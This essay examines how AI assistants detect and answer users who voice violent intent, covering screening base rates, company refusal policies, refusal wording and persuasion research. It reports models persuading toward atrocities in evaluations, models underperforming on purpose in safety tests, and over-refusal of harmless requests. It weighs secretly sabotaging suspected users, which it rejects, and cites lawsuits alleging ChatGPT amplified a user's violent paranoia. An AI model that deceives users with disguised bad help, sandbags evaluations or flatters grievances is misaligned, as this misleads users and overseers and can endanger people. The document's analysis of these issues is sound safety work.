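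The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower score is more worrying because if a note records the plot of a thriller as the writer's own intention, the mistake will affect later conversations. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preference for answers produced with or without the notes. It did not report separate results for harmless chats that sound violent, where mistakes are most likely.

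These were all internal tests on conversations that OpenAI designed to resemble high-risk situations. They measured whether ChatGPT gave the answer OpenAI wanted. They can't show whether real users with violent plans write like the simulated ones, or whether a safer answer changes what those users do next.

### Why most alarms would be false

A rough calculation shows how badly even an accurate detector performs when real attackers are rare. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* says the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Every other number here is an assumption.

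Suppose one user in a million, or 1,200 people, states a real plan to hurt someone in a given week. An automated screen catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A closer review of the flagged users then keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | People with a real plan | Harmless people |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by the screen | 1,140 | About 1.2 million |
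| Still flagged after review | About 1,026 | About 12,000 |

Only about one in 1,050 people flagged by the screen has a real plan. Among those still flagged after the review, about one in 13 does. Together, the two stages miss 174 of the 1,200 people they were meant to find.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all users who have a real plan. If one user in 100,000 had a real plan, almost half of the people left after review would be dangerous, but if only one in ten million did, fewer than 1% would be. Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of the base rate, and the companies may not have one either.

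Some of the other assumptions are probably generous. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per person per week is very low, given that each person may send many messages. If a screen wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes were independent, someone who sent 100 of them would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The review may also repeat the screen's mistakes, since both rely on the same words. A monologue convincing enough to fool a classifier might fool a person too.

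The number of reviews is itself a problem, because at five minutes each, 1.2 million reviews would take 100,000 hours, a full working week for 2,500 people. One solution is to add a second automated stage between the initial screen and the human reviewers. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues built such a system at Microsoft (*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, 2026), in which a simple classifier passes only suspicious cases to a slower, more expensive language model. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the classifier reduced calls to the language model by 97.1%.

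On separate test data labelled by humans, 86% of the system's detections were correct, and it caught 76% of the cases it should have detected. These figures don't carry over to violent intent, because the system detects risky behaviour in the AI's replies, such as claiming to have emotions, and doesn't try to infer what the user intends. Akpinar and colleagues also chose test data with plenty of positive examples, so a larger share of detections would probably be wrong in ordinary traffic. They warn against treating a single detection as proof of harm.

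### Acting on a doubtful signal

How sure an assistant needs to be depends on what it is about to do. Suppose a response does an amount of good B if the user is dangerous, and an amount of harm C if the user is harmless. If p is the chance that the user is dangerous, the response is worthwhile when

p·B > (1 − p)·C

With the invented numbers above, responding to the screen alone is worthwhile only if B is more than about 1,050 times C. After the review, B has to be about 12 times C. A slightly more careful answer could pass the first test, since it barely burdens a harmless user and might help prevent an injury. Closing an account or calling the police does a harmless user far more harm, so a provider needs better evidence before doing either.

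While it is still unsure, an assistant can ask a question, answer with more caution, or wait for more evidence.

Asking users about their purpose helps harmless users most, because a novelist can mention the novel and a frightened mother can say that she is frightened. But a reassuring answer is weak evidence that a user is harmless. If 95% of harmless users and 80% of dangerous ones would offer an innocent explanation, hearing one lowers the odds of danger by only about a sixth. An alarming answer is much stronger evidence. If 10% of dangerous users but only 0.1% of harmless ones would reply that they want to hurt somebody, that reply multiplies the odds of danger by 100.

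Questions are more useful with people who aren't hiding anything. Someone in a rage may say exactly what they mean to do, while someone who has planned for weeks has had time to think of a cover story. The wording probably matters too. "What do you need this for?" invites an excuse and can sound like an accusation. "What happened?" is easier for an angry person to answer, and the answer gives the assistant more information.

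A more cautious answer, such as a safe completion, doesn't depend on the user's honesty, but it is less useful when the whole request is ordinary, like the ex-partner's friendly message. How to respond when a user openly states a violent purpose is a separate question about the rules for refusing.

Waiting lets a pattern emerge if something like a safety summary preserves the earlier signs. There is often time to wait when the first signs appear, but not just before an attack. Among the 119 attackers in the U.S. Secret Service study who had said or written something concerning, 55% first did so more than two years before the attack, and 37% did so again on the day of the attack.

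If a furious user writes that he is going to kill the man next door, the assistant should ask at once what happened and where the two of them are now. It should not wait for a pattern to emerge, because the whole episode could be over in ten minutes. He will probably describe a dispute over noise or parking, and the assistant can then help him write a complaint. If he says he is on his way round with a knife, there is little doubt that he means it, and the situation is an emergency.

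Even a calm answer from the neighbour wouldn't rule out dangerous intent. The U.S. Secret Service describes a man who killed four people and injured thirteen in November 2017, the day after killing his wife. Over the previous year he had assaulted his neighbours, fired a gun in their direction and stabbed one of them. He complained that they were making methamphetamine and that the fumes were hurting his nine dogs. An assistant that had heard only his side might have thought the dispute was just about fumes.

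If the fixated teenager asks a single question about a past massacre, the assistant needs to do little beyond applying its usual limits on detail. Over several weeks, it can consider whether curiosity has turned into admiration, whether the teenager has begun to compare themselves with the killers, and whether they also talk about wanting to die. It may also be worth asking what draws them to the subject, because many of the young attackers in the FBI study had told somebody, though there were only eight of them.

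One of the attackers in the U.S. Secret Service study was a boy of 14 who became infatuated with the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School after hearing a song that mentioned it. He took a machete and a hatchet to school and told police he was going to "do Columbine better". The school expelled him, and his fixation grew worse. He told an online group about his plan to attack a school, and in September 2016 he shot three people at his old elementary school, killing one. He said later that the group was the first place where people had wanted to talk to him. A friendly question from an assistant might give a boy like that some of the attention he wants. But once he talks of outdoing Columbine, the assistant should not wait for a clearer sign.

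## Refusing openly: what to withhold and how to say it

When a user says outright that they want to hurt someone, an assistant has less need to guess their intent, but it still has to decide what to help with. Refusing everything, though simple, would mean refusing to tell a man how to reschedule a court hearing because of something he said about his ex-wife an hour earlier.

### Written rules on stated intent

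Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a user's stated purpose can change how Claude should respond. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife if a user asks, but if the user wants to know "so that I can kill my sister", Claude should withhold the instructions and may respond to the threat itself. It can then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims to have been joking or changes the subject.

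Claude's replies work like policies because many people send it similar messages. Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 people who might send the same message and choosing the reply that is best across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use them to hurt others. Claude can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because the answer wouldn't let them do much damage or would greatly benefit everyone else.

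A few extra words can change the best policy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that helping a harmless sender gains 1 point and explaining whittling to a dangerous one loses 50. Suppose also that everyone who made the threat harmlessly would later call it a joke, as would 80 of the 100 who meant it.

| Message | Harmless senders | Dangerous senders | Total gain | Total cost | Better policy |
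|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to whittle a knife | 999 | 1 | 999 | 50 | Help |
| The same, with the threat | 900 | 100 | 900 | 5,000 | Withhold |
| The same, after "I was joking" | 900 | 80 | 900 | 4,000 | Withhold |
| A soup recipe, after "I was joking" | 900 | 80 | 900 | 0 | Help |

Even though nine out of ten people who make this threat are harmless, withholding help that could be used to carry it out is the better policy. Saying afterwards that it was a joke changes little, because dangerous people say that too. The assistant can still help with requests that wouldn't aid a murder, such as one for a soup recipe.

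The knife example is awkward because nobody who wants a knife needs to whittle one. If the instructions add so little that each dangerous sender accounts for only 2 points of harm, the total harm in the second row falls to 200 and the calculation favours helping. Anthropic discusses a similar problem with instructions for making dangerous gases, and says that handing them over without hesitation would be out of character for Claude even if the user could find them elsewhere. A more practical reason to refuse is that cheerfully explaining whittling to someone who has just announced a murder treats the murder as normal, which may encourage the person more than the instructions help them.

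Anthropic also has seven absolute prohibitions, including ones on mass-casualty weapons and sexual abuse material involving children. Helping one person to kill another isn't on the list, so a case like the ex-partner's is a matter of judgement, within limits. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to assist someone who has "clearly displayed an intention to harm others", but it also doesn't want Claude to assume bad intent unnecessarily or lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

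OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 instead tells models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or safe completion. Facilitating acts of violence is a red line, and no user or developer can override the rules against causing direct physical harm. The detailed rules are in "Stay in bounds", which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as covering every reason OpenAI intends its models to have for refusing. Mowshowitz's outline of an earlier version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, includes rules against encouraging illicit behaviour and contributing to violent extremism, and a rule that the assistant should try to prevent imminent real-world harm.

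OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, but its approach to users who state a harmful aim has probably not changed much. The August 2026 changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits, and Mowshowitz found the October 2026 version close to its predecessor.

Both companies' models should withhold help with an open threat. How long they should take the threat into account is less clear. In Anthropic's example, the model does so for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI has a general rule that when it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the assistant should assume the earlier context still matters, if that is plausible, and consider how much time has passed between messages. This rule is about following ordinary instructions, but it would make sense for threats too. OpenAI's safety summaries can also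 carry a concern into later conversations.

### Judging the answer or the asker

OpenAI used to favour flat refusals. In its 2024 *Introducing the Model Spec*, the ideal reply to someone who wanted tips on getting away with shoplifting was "I can't help with that."

A model that relies on flat refusals has to decide which requests it should answer. Under safe completion, it judges its answer instead, whoever is asking. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits the argument for safe completion to Yuan and colleagues (2025), who wanted models to meet the user's underlying need while leaving out harmful details.

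A safe completion works well when intent is unclear. Anthropic gives the example of a question about the tactics of people who prey on children, which could come from a worried parent or from someone who wants to copy them. The response could describe the warning signs and suggest how to talk to a child about them, without including anything that reads like instructions. This gives a parent most of what they need and a predator very little, so the response doesn't have to depend on which of them is asking.

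Safe completion works less well once the user has declared an intention to cause harm. The expected harm from an answer depends on how likely the user is to mean harm, how much the answer would help, and how bad the result would be. Safe completion reduces how much the answer helps, but only if the dangerous part can be separated from the rest. When the ex-partner asks for a friendly message, there is no dangerous part to leave out, because the message is harmless in itself and he would use all of it.

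The idea of an underlying need is also hard to apply to harm-seeking users, because their underlying need may be the harm. By contrast, a man who asks for a lock-picking guide may have lost his keys, and an assistant can help him find a locksmith. An assistant could look for a deeper need in a harm-seeking user, such as one arising from loneliness or humiliation, but that is closer to persuasion than to a better answer to the question.

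While a user's intent is unclear, an assistant can mostly judge the answer itself. After a credible threat, it also has to consider what the user has said they want to do.

### What to withhold after a threat

Neither company publishes a step-by-step method for this, but their rules suggest one:

1. Identify what the user has asked for and what the answer would let them do.
2. Estimate the uplift for this person, given what they have already said.
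3. Withhold whatever would serve the stated aim, say openly that you are doing so, and help with the rest.
4. Decide how long to stay cautious, and about which subjects.

The second step differs from the usual way of measuring uplift, which is to check whether anyone could find the same thing with a web search. Suppose a man says that he wants to make his former partner suffer for leaving him, and then asks for a friendly message that will persuade her to meet. He could find friendly messages online. But she has stopped answering him, perhaps because everything he writes sounds angry, and an assistant can write the friendly message that he can't. The uplift might therefore be large for him, even though it would be trivial for most people.

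The assistant should therefore decline to write the message and tell him so. His later requests need the same treatment, one at a time.

| He asks for | What it could add to his plan | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The friendly message | A meeting that she would otherwise refuse | Decline |
| Edits to his own draft, to make it sound calmer | The same meeting | Decline |
| Her new address | A way to reach her without her consent | Decline |
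| A quiet café near her office | Possibly a place to wait for her | Decline |
| An explanation of how custody hearings work | Very little | Explain |
| A letter to his solicitor about seeing his child | Very little, since the solicitor will read it first | Help, but don't include messages meant for her |
| Help with a job application | Nothing | Help as usual |

An assistant would normally answer the café request without hesitation. Anthropic says that thinking in terms of policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. For each piece, the assistant can ask whether helping would bring him closer to her, or make him more frightening to her, if he meant what he said. The café request fails this test, but the assistant can still help with the job application.

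All of this assumes a clear threat. If the man had said only that she would be sorry, he might have meant that she would miss him, so the assistant should first ask what happened.

Suppose he now says that he was just angry and would never hurt her. He may well be telling the truth. The assistant can accept this politely and still not write the message, since a man who did want to hurt her would say the same thing. If he is harmless, he loses little, because he can write to her himself.

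That small burden is a reason to make caution narrow and let it last. An assistant can keep declining for months to help him find or contact one woman without inconveniencing him much, but if it treats his every request as suspect, even help with his tax return, it should stop doing so quickly. In the neighbour's case, a month of calm after a threat shouted in anger would be a fair reason to help with a letter about the fence. The same month is weaker evidence in the ex-partner's case, because he was already patient.

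### Requests to turn other people to violence

Some users want to get other people to cause harm. They may ask for a post that makes a massacre sound heroic, or a speech that would persuade a friend to join in. Such text can be dangerous even if it contains no dangerous facts, so an assistant that checks only for dangerous facts will miss it. Honesty rules wouldn't prevent it either, because Anthropic doesn't regard a persuasive essay as a lie when the user and Claude both know that Claude isn't giving its own opinion. Whether Claude should write the essay depends on the harm it might do.

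*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests how readily models try to persuade. One model was told to convince another, which played a human who disagreed, that a statement was true. A separate model then judged whether each message attempted persuasion, regardless of whether it was likely to succeed.

The 600 statements ranged from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories. A hundred of them urged the listener to do something indefensible, such as torture, mass murder or human trafficking. GPT-4o tried to persuade the listener 59 times on these 100 topics, but refused every time when the researchers rewrote them as requests for direct help.

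Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro made an attempt on only around 30% of the harmful topics, while OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's smaller Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused. The exact figures depend on the judge. On a sample of messages that three researchers labelled by hand, the judging model agreed with them 84% of the time overall but only 77% of the time on the harmful topics. When Kowal and colleagues tried other models as judge and listener, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 56% to 74%.

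The results had changed when the team tested newer models in February 2026 (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade anyone on the harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time when set to do little reasoning before answering, and about 25% when set to do a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so 35% of the time on the same topics, so Google's newer model was mostly worse. More reasoning made no difference to the other two, which were already near zero. All three models have since had successors, and a provider can't assume that a good or bad result carries over. Results for Google's releases had gone up and down over the previous year with no clear trend.

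In the test, the model argued with the listener directly. A harm-seeking user would be more likely to ask for something to post or send, which Kowal and colleagues didn't measure. They also couldn't ethically find out whether such arguments work on real people. But GPT-4o's results show that a model can learn to refuse "help me do this" without learning to refuse "convince somebody to do this", which is a good reason to test for both. The later GPT and Claude results show that providers can fix the problem.

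An assistant needs to consider what would happen if a reader agreed with the text it writes. A novelist who needs a recruiter's speech and a teacher preparing a class on propaganda both have good reasons to ask for one. A safe completion can explain how such a speech works on its listeners, or give the recruiter a few lines in a scene where someone answers back, without producing a finished piece that anyone could post. The assistant can offer much less to a harasser who has named a real target. One of Anthropic's examples of what Claude shouldn't do is help someone manipulate another person into self-harm.

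### Limiting detail about past attacks

A person can also move towards violence without anybody trying to persuade them. Plain facts about earlier killers may be enough to feed the teenager's fixation. This is the argument for the limits on detail about past mass attacks that OpenAI announced in its October 2026 post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*.

The limits are a pure form of safe completion, since they apply whatever the user's reasons. They make sense mainly as a way to avoid feeding an obsession. They do little to reduce uplift in the usual sense, because most of the details are easy to find online. But a library book about a killer ends, while an assistant will answer the fortieth question about him as readily as the first and follow the user's interest wherever it goes.

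These refusals also hinder researchers and journalists. A reporter covering an attack may want to compare it with earlier ones before a deadline. A criminologist may want the same twenty facts about each of 200 attackers, which is tedious work that assistants do well. School threat assessors learn from detailed histories such as the U.S. Secret Service's account of the boy who wanted to outdo Columbine, and some of the details they find useful might also interest an admirer. These people can usually go back to police reports and court records, so they mainly lose time. They will lose less if OpenAI lets its assistant discuss motives and missed warnings than if it restricts anything to do with a perpetrator.

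There are ways to reduce the burden on legitimate users. Mowshowitz's outline of the Model Spec includes a rule that lets users ask for transformations of restricted or sensitive content. If that rule still holds and applies here, a historian who already has a police report could ask ChatGPT to summarise it. A provider could also relax the limit for a university or newsroom that vouches for its staff. Anthropic already lets its business customers change some of Claude's defaults, and asks Claude to judge whether an unusual instruction makes sense for a legitimate business. The exemption would have to belong to the institution, because anyone can claim to be a journalist.

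The limits may also send some teenagers elsewhere. The boy in the Secret Service's account found the company he wanted in an online group, and a forum full of a killer's admirers is a worse place to ask questions than ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't shown how often this happens, and it would be hard to measure. The limits still seem reasonable, as long as ChatGPT says when it is leaving something out, so that a researcher knows to look further.

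### How to word a refusal

Most research on the wording of refusals is about whether people like them. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 American adults a series of questions and answers and told them to imagine a reason for asking each question. Somebody asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Each participant rated eight answers, four of them while imagining a malicious role.

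The answers either complied fully or refused in one of four ways. Some refused flatly, some gave a reason, some pointed to a safer topic, and some used what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, in which the model appears to cooperate but is deliberately vague and never says that it is refusing.

People liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone malicious. Among the refusals, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered their ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. They rated refusals that gave a reason slightly higher than those that changed the subject, especially for seeming transparent. The assigned motive hardly affected the ratings overall, although people in a malicious role reacted worse to refusals than people in a harmless one.

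Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals instead of detecting intent. For users who want to cause harm, this conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The participants were playing parts, nobody could check how seriously they took the role-play, and the questions were mild enough to look innocent on their own. The reactions of someone pretending to want offensive jokes are weak evidence of how a man who wants to frighten his ex-partner would react. It is also not clear that a refusal should count as a success because such a man finds it satisfying.

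Models' actual replies are rather different from the ones those participants liked. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and had another model classify the replies. The models declined 77% of all requests and 95% of those involving violent crimes. In 70% of refusals, the reason given was that the request was wrong or harmful. Only 6% referred to the company's rules, and 23% gave no reason. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

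Li and colleagues worry that this moral judgement will shame or provoke people. They point out that even a sympathetic reply can insult the user. When asked about injuring someone, one model suggested that the user see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. That may be good advice, but a user could easily hear it as "you must be ill". The study looked only at what models wrote, so it can't show whether anyone felt shamed. It does suggest a problem with the harasser, who may enjoy provoking a moral lecture.

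In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to improve refusals by borrowing from crisis counselling. They gave an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, long instructions for replying to dangerous requests in five areas, including violence and weapons. Each reply was to contain a kind but clear refusal, a small step to calm things down, a suitable source of help and a short hopeful ending. On 500 test requests, the average score for refusal quality rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100.

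The scoring criteria largely matched the model's instructions. One of the four criteria was whether the reply mentioned an outside source of help, and the share of replies that did so rose from 65% to 95%. This shows that the model followed its instructions, but not that the replies calmed anybody down. No users took part, and the scores came from another AI model. Barmina and colleagues checked that model's scores on 50 replies against those of two human raters, a psychology PhD student and a business-informatics student, and found moderate agreement.

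The instructions also nearly doubled the rate of refusal, from 12.4% to 24%, on a separate set of 250 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. When Barmina and colleagues used such replies as training data instead of giving instructions, the model sometimes mistook victims and witnesses for people who meant to commit violence. If a woman writes that her ex-partner has threatened her, such a model might encourage her to reflect on her anger when she needs advice on staying safe.

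None of the three studies measured how real harm-seeking users react, so any advice on wording is partly guesswork. A short, specific refusal seems safest. To the man who wants to contact his ex-partner, an assistant could write: "I won't help you get in touch with her after what you said about making her suffer. I can help you prepare for the custody hearing." This tells him what the assistant won't do and why, without calling him sick or evil. It also doesn't dwell on how frightened she would be, which might appeal to him if he wants her to be afraid. If someone's life may be in danger, the assistant should also refer the user to emergency services. Anthropic requires Claude to do this regardless of what a business customer has told it.

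### Why not give bad help in secret?

Because vague answers are popular, designers might be tempted to have an assistant pretend to help the ex-partner and do it badly, instead of refusing. It could write a message so stiff that no one would reply, or send him on a long search that would find nothing.

Deliberately giving him bad help has some merit. After a refusal, he knows at once that he needs to try another tool, whereas bad help might keep him busy for an evening. Bad help also gives him nothing to argue with or resent. If the alternative is that a woman gets hurt, many people would think a little deception is justified.

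Anthropic rules out giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude doesn't have to explain why it is declining, but it has to make clear that it isn't helping, or isn't helping fully. This is partly about honesty in general, since Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies. Claude also talks to so many people that a deception which looks justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

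False alarms make this a practical matter as well as one of principle. In the rough calculation for ChatGPT's users, only about one in 13 of the people still under suspicion after a review had a real plan. Secretly sabotaging all of them would mean giving deliberately bad answers to about 12 harmless people for every dangerous one. Some of the 12 would be novelists, who would get a worse chapter. But one might be a woman trying to work out how her stalker keeps finding her, and a plausible wrong answer could put her in danger. If the assistant refused openly, she would know to explain herself or ask someone else.

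Giving a deliberately bad answer may not stop the user. The ex-partner can see that a message is stiff and ask for another. Wrong information about something dangerous could also hurt people who have nothing to do with the plan.

Training a model to sabotage some users also means training it to judge who deserves honest work, hide that judgement and produce something that passes for a real attempt. Nobody knows how to confine that skill to users who intend harm. Researchers have already found models deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations. A provider that had trained its model to fail secretly would find it harder to tell whether such underperformance was a fault or intended behaviour.

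A vague partial answer falls between sabotage and safe completion. It may contain nothing false, but it leaves the user thinking they got a full reply. Adding a sentence such as "I've left out the specifics" would remove the deception. Zheng and colleagues didn't test an answer like that, so it isn't clear how popular partial compliance would remain with the disclosure. It would probably keep some of its popularity because users would still get something useful, but lose some because part of the appeal may have been the lack of an open refusal.

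The hardest case for openness is the old philosophical one in which a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is hiding. Many people think the householder should lie. The householder's choice is hard partly because refusing to answer may give the victim away. But an assistant that refuses to look up someone's address reveals nothing about where that person lives, so it can protect them without lying.

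## Talking a person out of it

After refusing to write the ex-partner's message, an assistant can keep talking to him and might try to change his mind. Its chances of success depend on why he wants to hurt her.

One user may want a woman to suffer because he believes she deserves it, and evidence can change that belief. Another wants to hit his neighbour because he is furious, and fury usually passes. A third harasses people simply because he enjoys hurting them, and it is hard to argue him out of enjoying it.

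### Changing a belief

The best evidence that a chatbot can change a firmly held belief comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with them over three rounds, using evidence about that theory, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later.

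*Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the public data contained stray rows from a coding error and that the analysis hadn't screened participants as the paper described. The researchers say the corrected results are much the same, and the data archive that Costello and colleagues updated in September 2026 still gives a fall of about 20%. More reassuringly, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

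*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports experiments by the original team to find out which part of the conversation lowers belief. In the first, with 1,290 American adults, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of the replies or presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. In a second experiment, with 903 people, the dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for an unrelated chat. A single tailored message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect.

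Effects of this size might not stop the ex-partner. In the simple model of his choice, his wish for her to suffer was worth 10 points, and he went ahead with a total of 5. If that wish is proportional to his belief that she deserves to suffer, the average fall in belief in the second experiment, from 80.5 to 65.9, would cut the 10 points to about 8.2. His total would then be 3.2, and he would still go ahead. But some people moved much further than the average. Of those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it, and a man who no longer thinks she deserves to suffer might drop the plan.

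Two other trials come closer to hostility and violence. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one such theory. Ynet's *Brief chat with AI significantly reduces belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that belief fell by 16%, positive views of Jews rose by 25%, and the effects lasted weeks. The ex-partner would similarly need a better opinion of the person he blames, although endorsing a theory about Jews is not the same as planning to hurt a Jewish person.

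The other trial measured support for violence directly. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited 1,042 people with conspiratorial views about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, about a week after it happened. Belief fell by about 7 points more after a debunking dialogue than after an irrelevant one. Support for political violence didn't change, averaging 12.1 after the debunking dialogue and 12.0 after the irrelevant one. Support was already so low that it had little room to fall, so the trial can't show how a chatbot would affect people who do support violence.

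Private grievances pose another problem because a chatbot has plenty of information about famous conspiracy theories but none about the ex-partner's marriage. It can't check whether she turned the children against him. The same researchers' experiment after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 is mildly encouraging. Hardly anyone knew anything about the gunman's motives, so the model argued less from facts and more often urged caution or asked questions. Belief still fell by about 7 points. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, people also became less convinced of a conspiracy theory after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on its uncertainties. An assistant could ask the ex-partner how he knows that she meant to hurt him, and what else might explain what she did.

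Some grievances are true. A user who wants to make a woman suffer may be right that she lied to the court about him. If she did, an assistant that tried to argue him out of that belief would be wrong, and he would have good reason to stop listening. The assistant can accept that she may have lied and still dispute that this justifies making her suffer.

### Cooling an emotion

The people in those trials were filling in online surveys, whereas the neighbour is shouting through a wall and may not be able to weigh evidence until he has calmed down. Kjærvik and Bushman pooled 154 studies of anger in 2024 and found that activities that lower physical arousal, such as slow breathing and relaxation, reduced anger. Those that raise it, such as jogging or hitting a punchbag, didn't help on average. This is a reason to be careful with venting, because an assistant that keeps asking what else the man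 next door has done may sound sympathetic while keeping the neighbour angry.

An assistant might also try to make a user feel sorry for the victim. Hangartner and colleagues tested this on Twitter in a 2021 study of 1,350 people who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. The researchers replied to some with an appeal to empathy, to others with a joke and to others with a warning about consequences, and left a control group alone. People who received the appeal to empathy deleted more of their old xenophobic posts than the control group did (by 0.2 standard deviations) and wrote fewer new ones over the next four weeks (by 0.1). The jokes and warnings had no consistent effect.

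This small success seems to conflict with the prediction that stressing a victim's pain encourages a user who wants to cause it, but both could be right. Many people who post racist remarks may never have pictured anyone reading them, and a small average benefit could hide a minority who were pleased to hear that they had hurt someone. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found no benefit from appeals to empathy or harm, although they didn't test these separately in a randomised comparison. An appeal to sympathy may be worth trying on someone thoughtless, but it is unlikely to work on someone who has just said that he wants a particular woman to suffer.

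### What human helpers have achieved

Counsellors who work with violent people usually have weeks or months, and many avoid arguing. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor asks questions that lead people to give their own reasons for changing. McMurran's 2009 review of 19 studies with offenders found that the method could keep people in treatment and sometimes changed their behaviour, but the results varied and most of the studies concerned drink or drugs. In a 2013 trial by Crane and Eckhardt, men who had one such session before a court-ordered programme for partner violence attended more of the programme, but the session had no clear direct effect on reoffending.

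Exit programmes help people leave violent extremist groups, often by combining counselling with help in finding work or housing. It is hard to tell how well they work, because the people who join have often half decided to leave already and few evaluations have a comparison group. A 2018 study by Webber and colleagues did have one, and looked at former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lankan detention. Those who went through a full rehabilitation programme became less extreme in their views than those who received a minimal version. But the groups were not randomly assigned, and the full programme included too many other activities for the study to isolate the effect of talking.

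Chatbots have even less of a record in this field. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) describes their use in preventing violent extremism as largely untested. Youth workers and other practitioners told Blasiak's team that a chatbot should lead people to human helpers rather than replace those helpers. One chatbot already tries to do roughly this for people who search for images of child abuse.

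### When cruelty is the reward

Very little research exists on treating people who enjoy cruelty. The nearest evidence concerns psychopathy, which overlaps with sadism but isn't the same thing. In 1992 Rice, Harris and Cormier reported on men who had been through a therapeutic community in a maximum-security hospital in Ontario. Over roughly ten years, 77% of the treated psychopaths committed another violent offence, compared with 55% of similar men who had not been in the programme. Among offenders who weren't psychopaths, the figures were 22% for treated men and 39% for untreated men. The researchers suspected that the programme had taught psychopaths to read other people's feelings, a skill they then used to exploit people.

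Many clinicians took this to mean that treatment makes psychopaths worse. But the programme was strange, even for its time. Patients had to take part, they ran much of the therapy themselves, and the methods included LSD and marathon group sessions in the nude. Salekin reviewed 42 treatment studies in 2002 and found that most patients benefited, although many of the studies were too weak to support much optimism. D'Silva, Duggan and McCarthy concluded in 2004 that the research was not good enough to show whether treatment does harm.

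A 2006 study by Caldwell and colleagues of 141 young offenders with psychopathic traits in Wisconsin is more hopeful. Those held in ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely to commit violence in the community within two years as those who had been in an intensive treatment centre. This was not a randomised trial either, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such people are untreatable.

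This evidence offers little hope that an assistant can change the harasser. Trained staff at the Wisconsin centre worked with the same teenagers for months and controlled their daily privileges. An assistant may have twenty minutes with somebody who can end the conversation at any time. If the Ontario researchers were right about what went wrong, a long discussion of how his victims feel could even teach him what hurts them most.

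The assistant should probably be brief and rather dull with a user who wants to cause harm. It can refuse without showing shock and decline to debate whether cruelty is wrong. If the user says that his own behaviour worries him, the assistant should take this seriously, because he has given a reason to change that it could not have supplied. It can then ask what worries him and suggest a therapist.

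### Feeding the grievance

An assistant can also make matters worse by agreeing. In November 2026 a North Carolina man, James Gates, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him as their marriage broke down. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, the complaint says the chatbot "acted as an echo chamber and amplifier" for her belief that he was spying on her and would leave her with nothing. She allegedly presented questions about a poison as self-protection, and ChatGPT allegedly told her she was asking one of them "for exactly the right reason".

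These are one side's allegations. Prosecutors had charged the wife with attempted murder but dropped the case in April, citing insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it banned her and gave information to the police. According to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*, the suit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. In a similar suit covered by Fortune (2025), the heirs of an 83-year-old woman allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions about her before he killed her.

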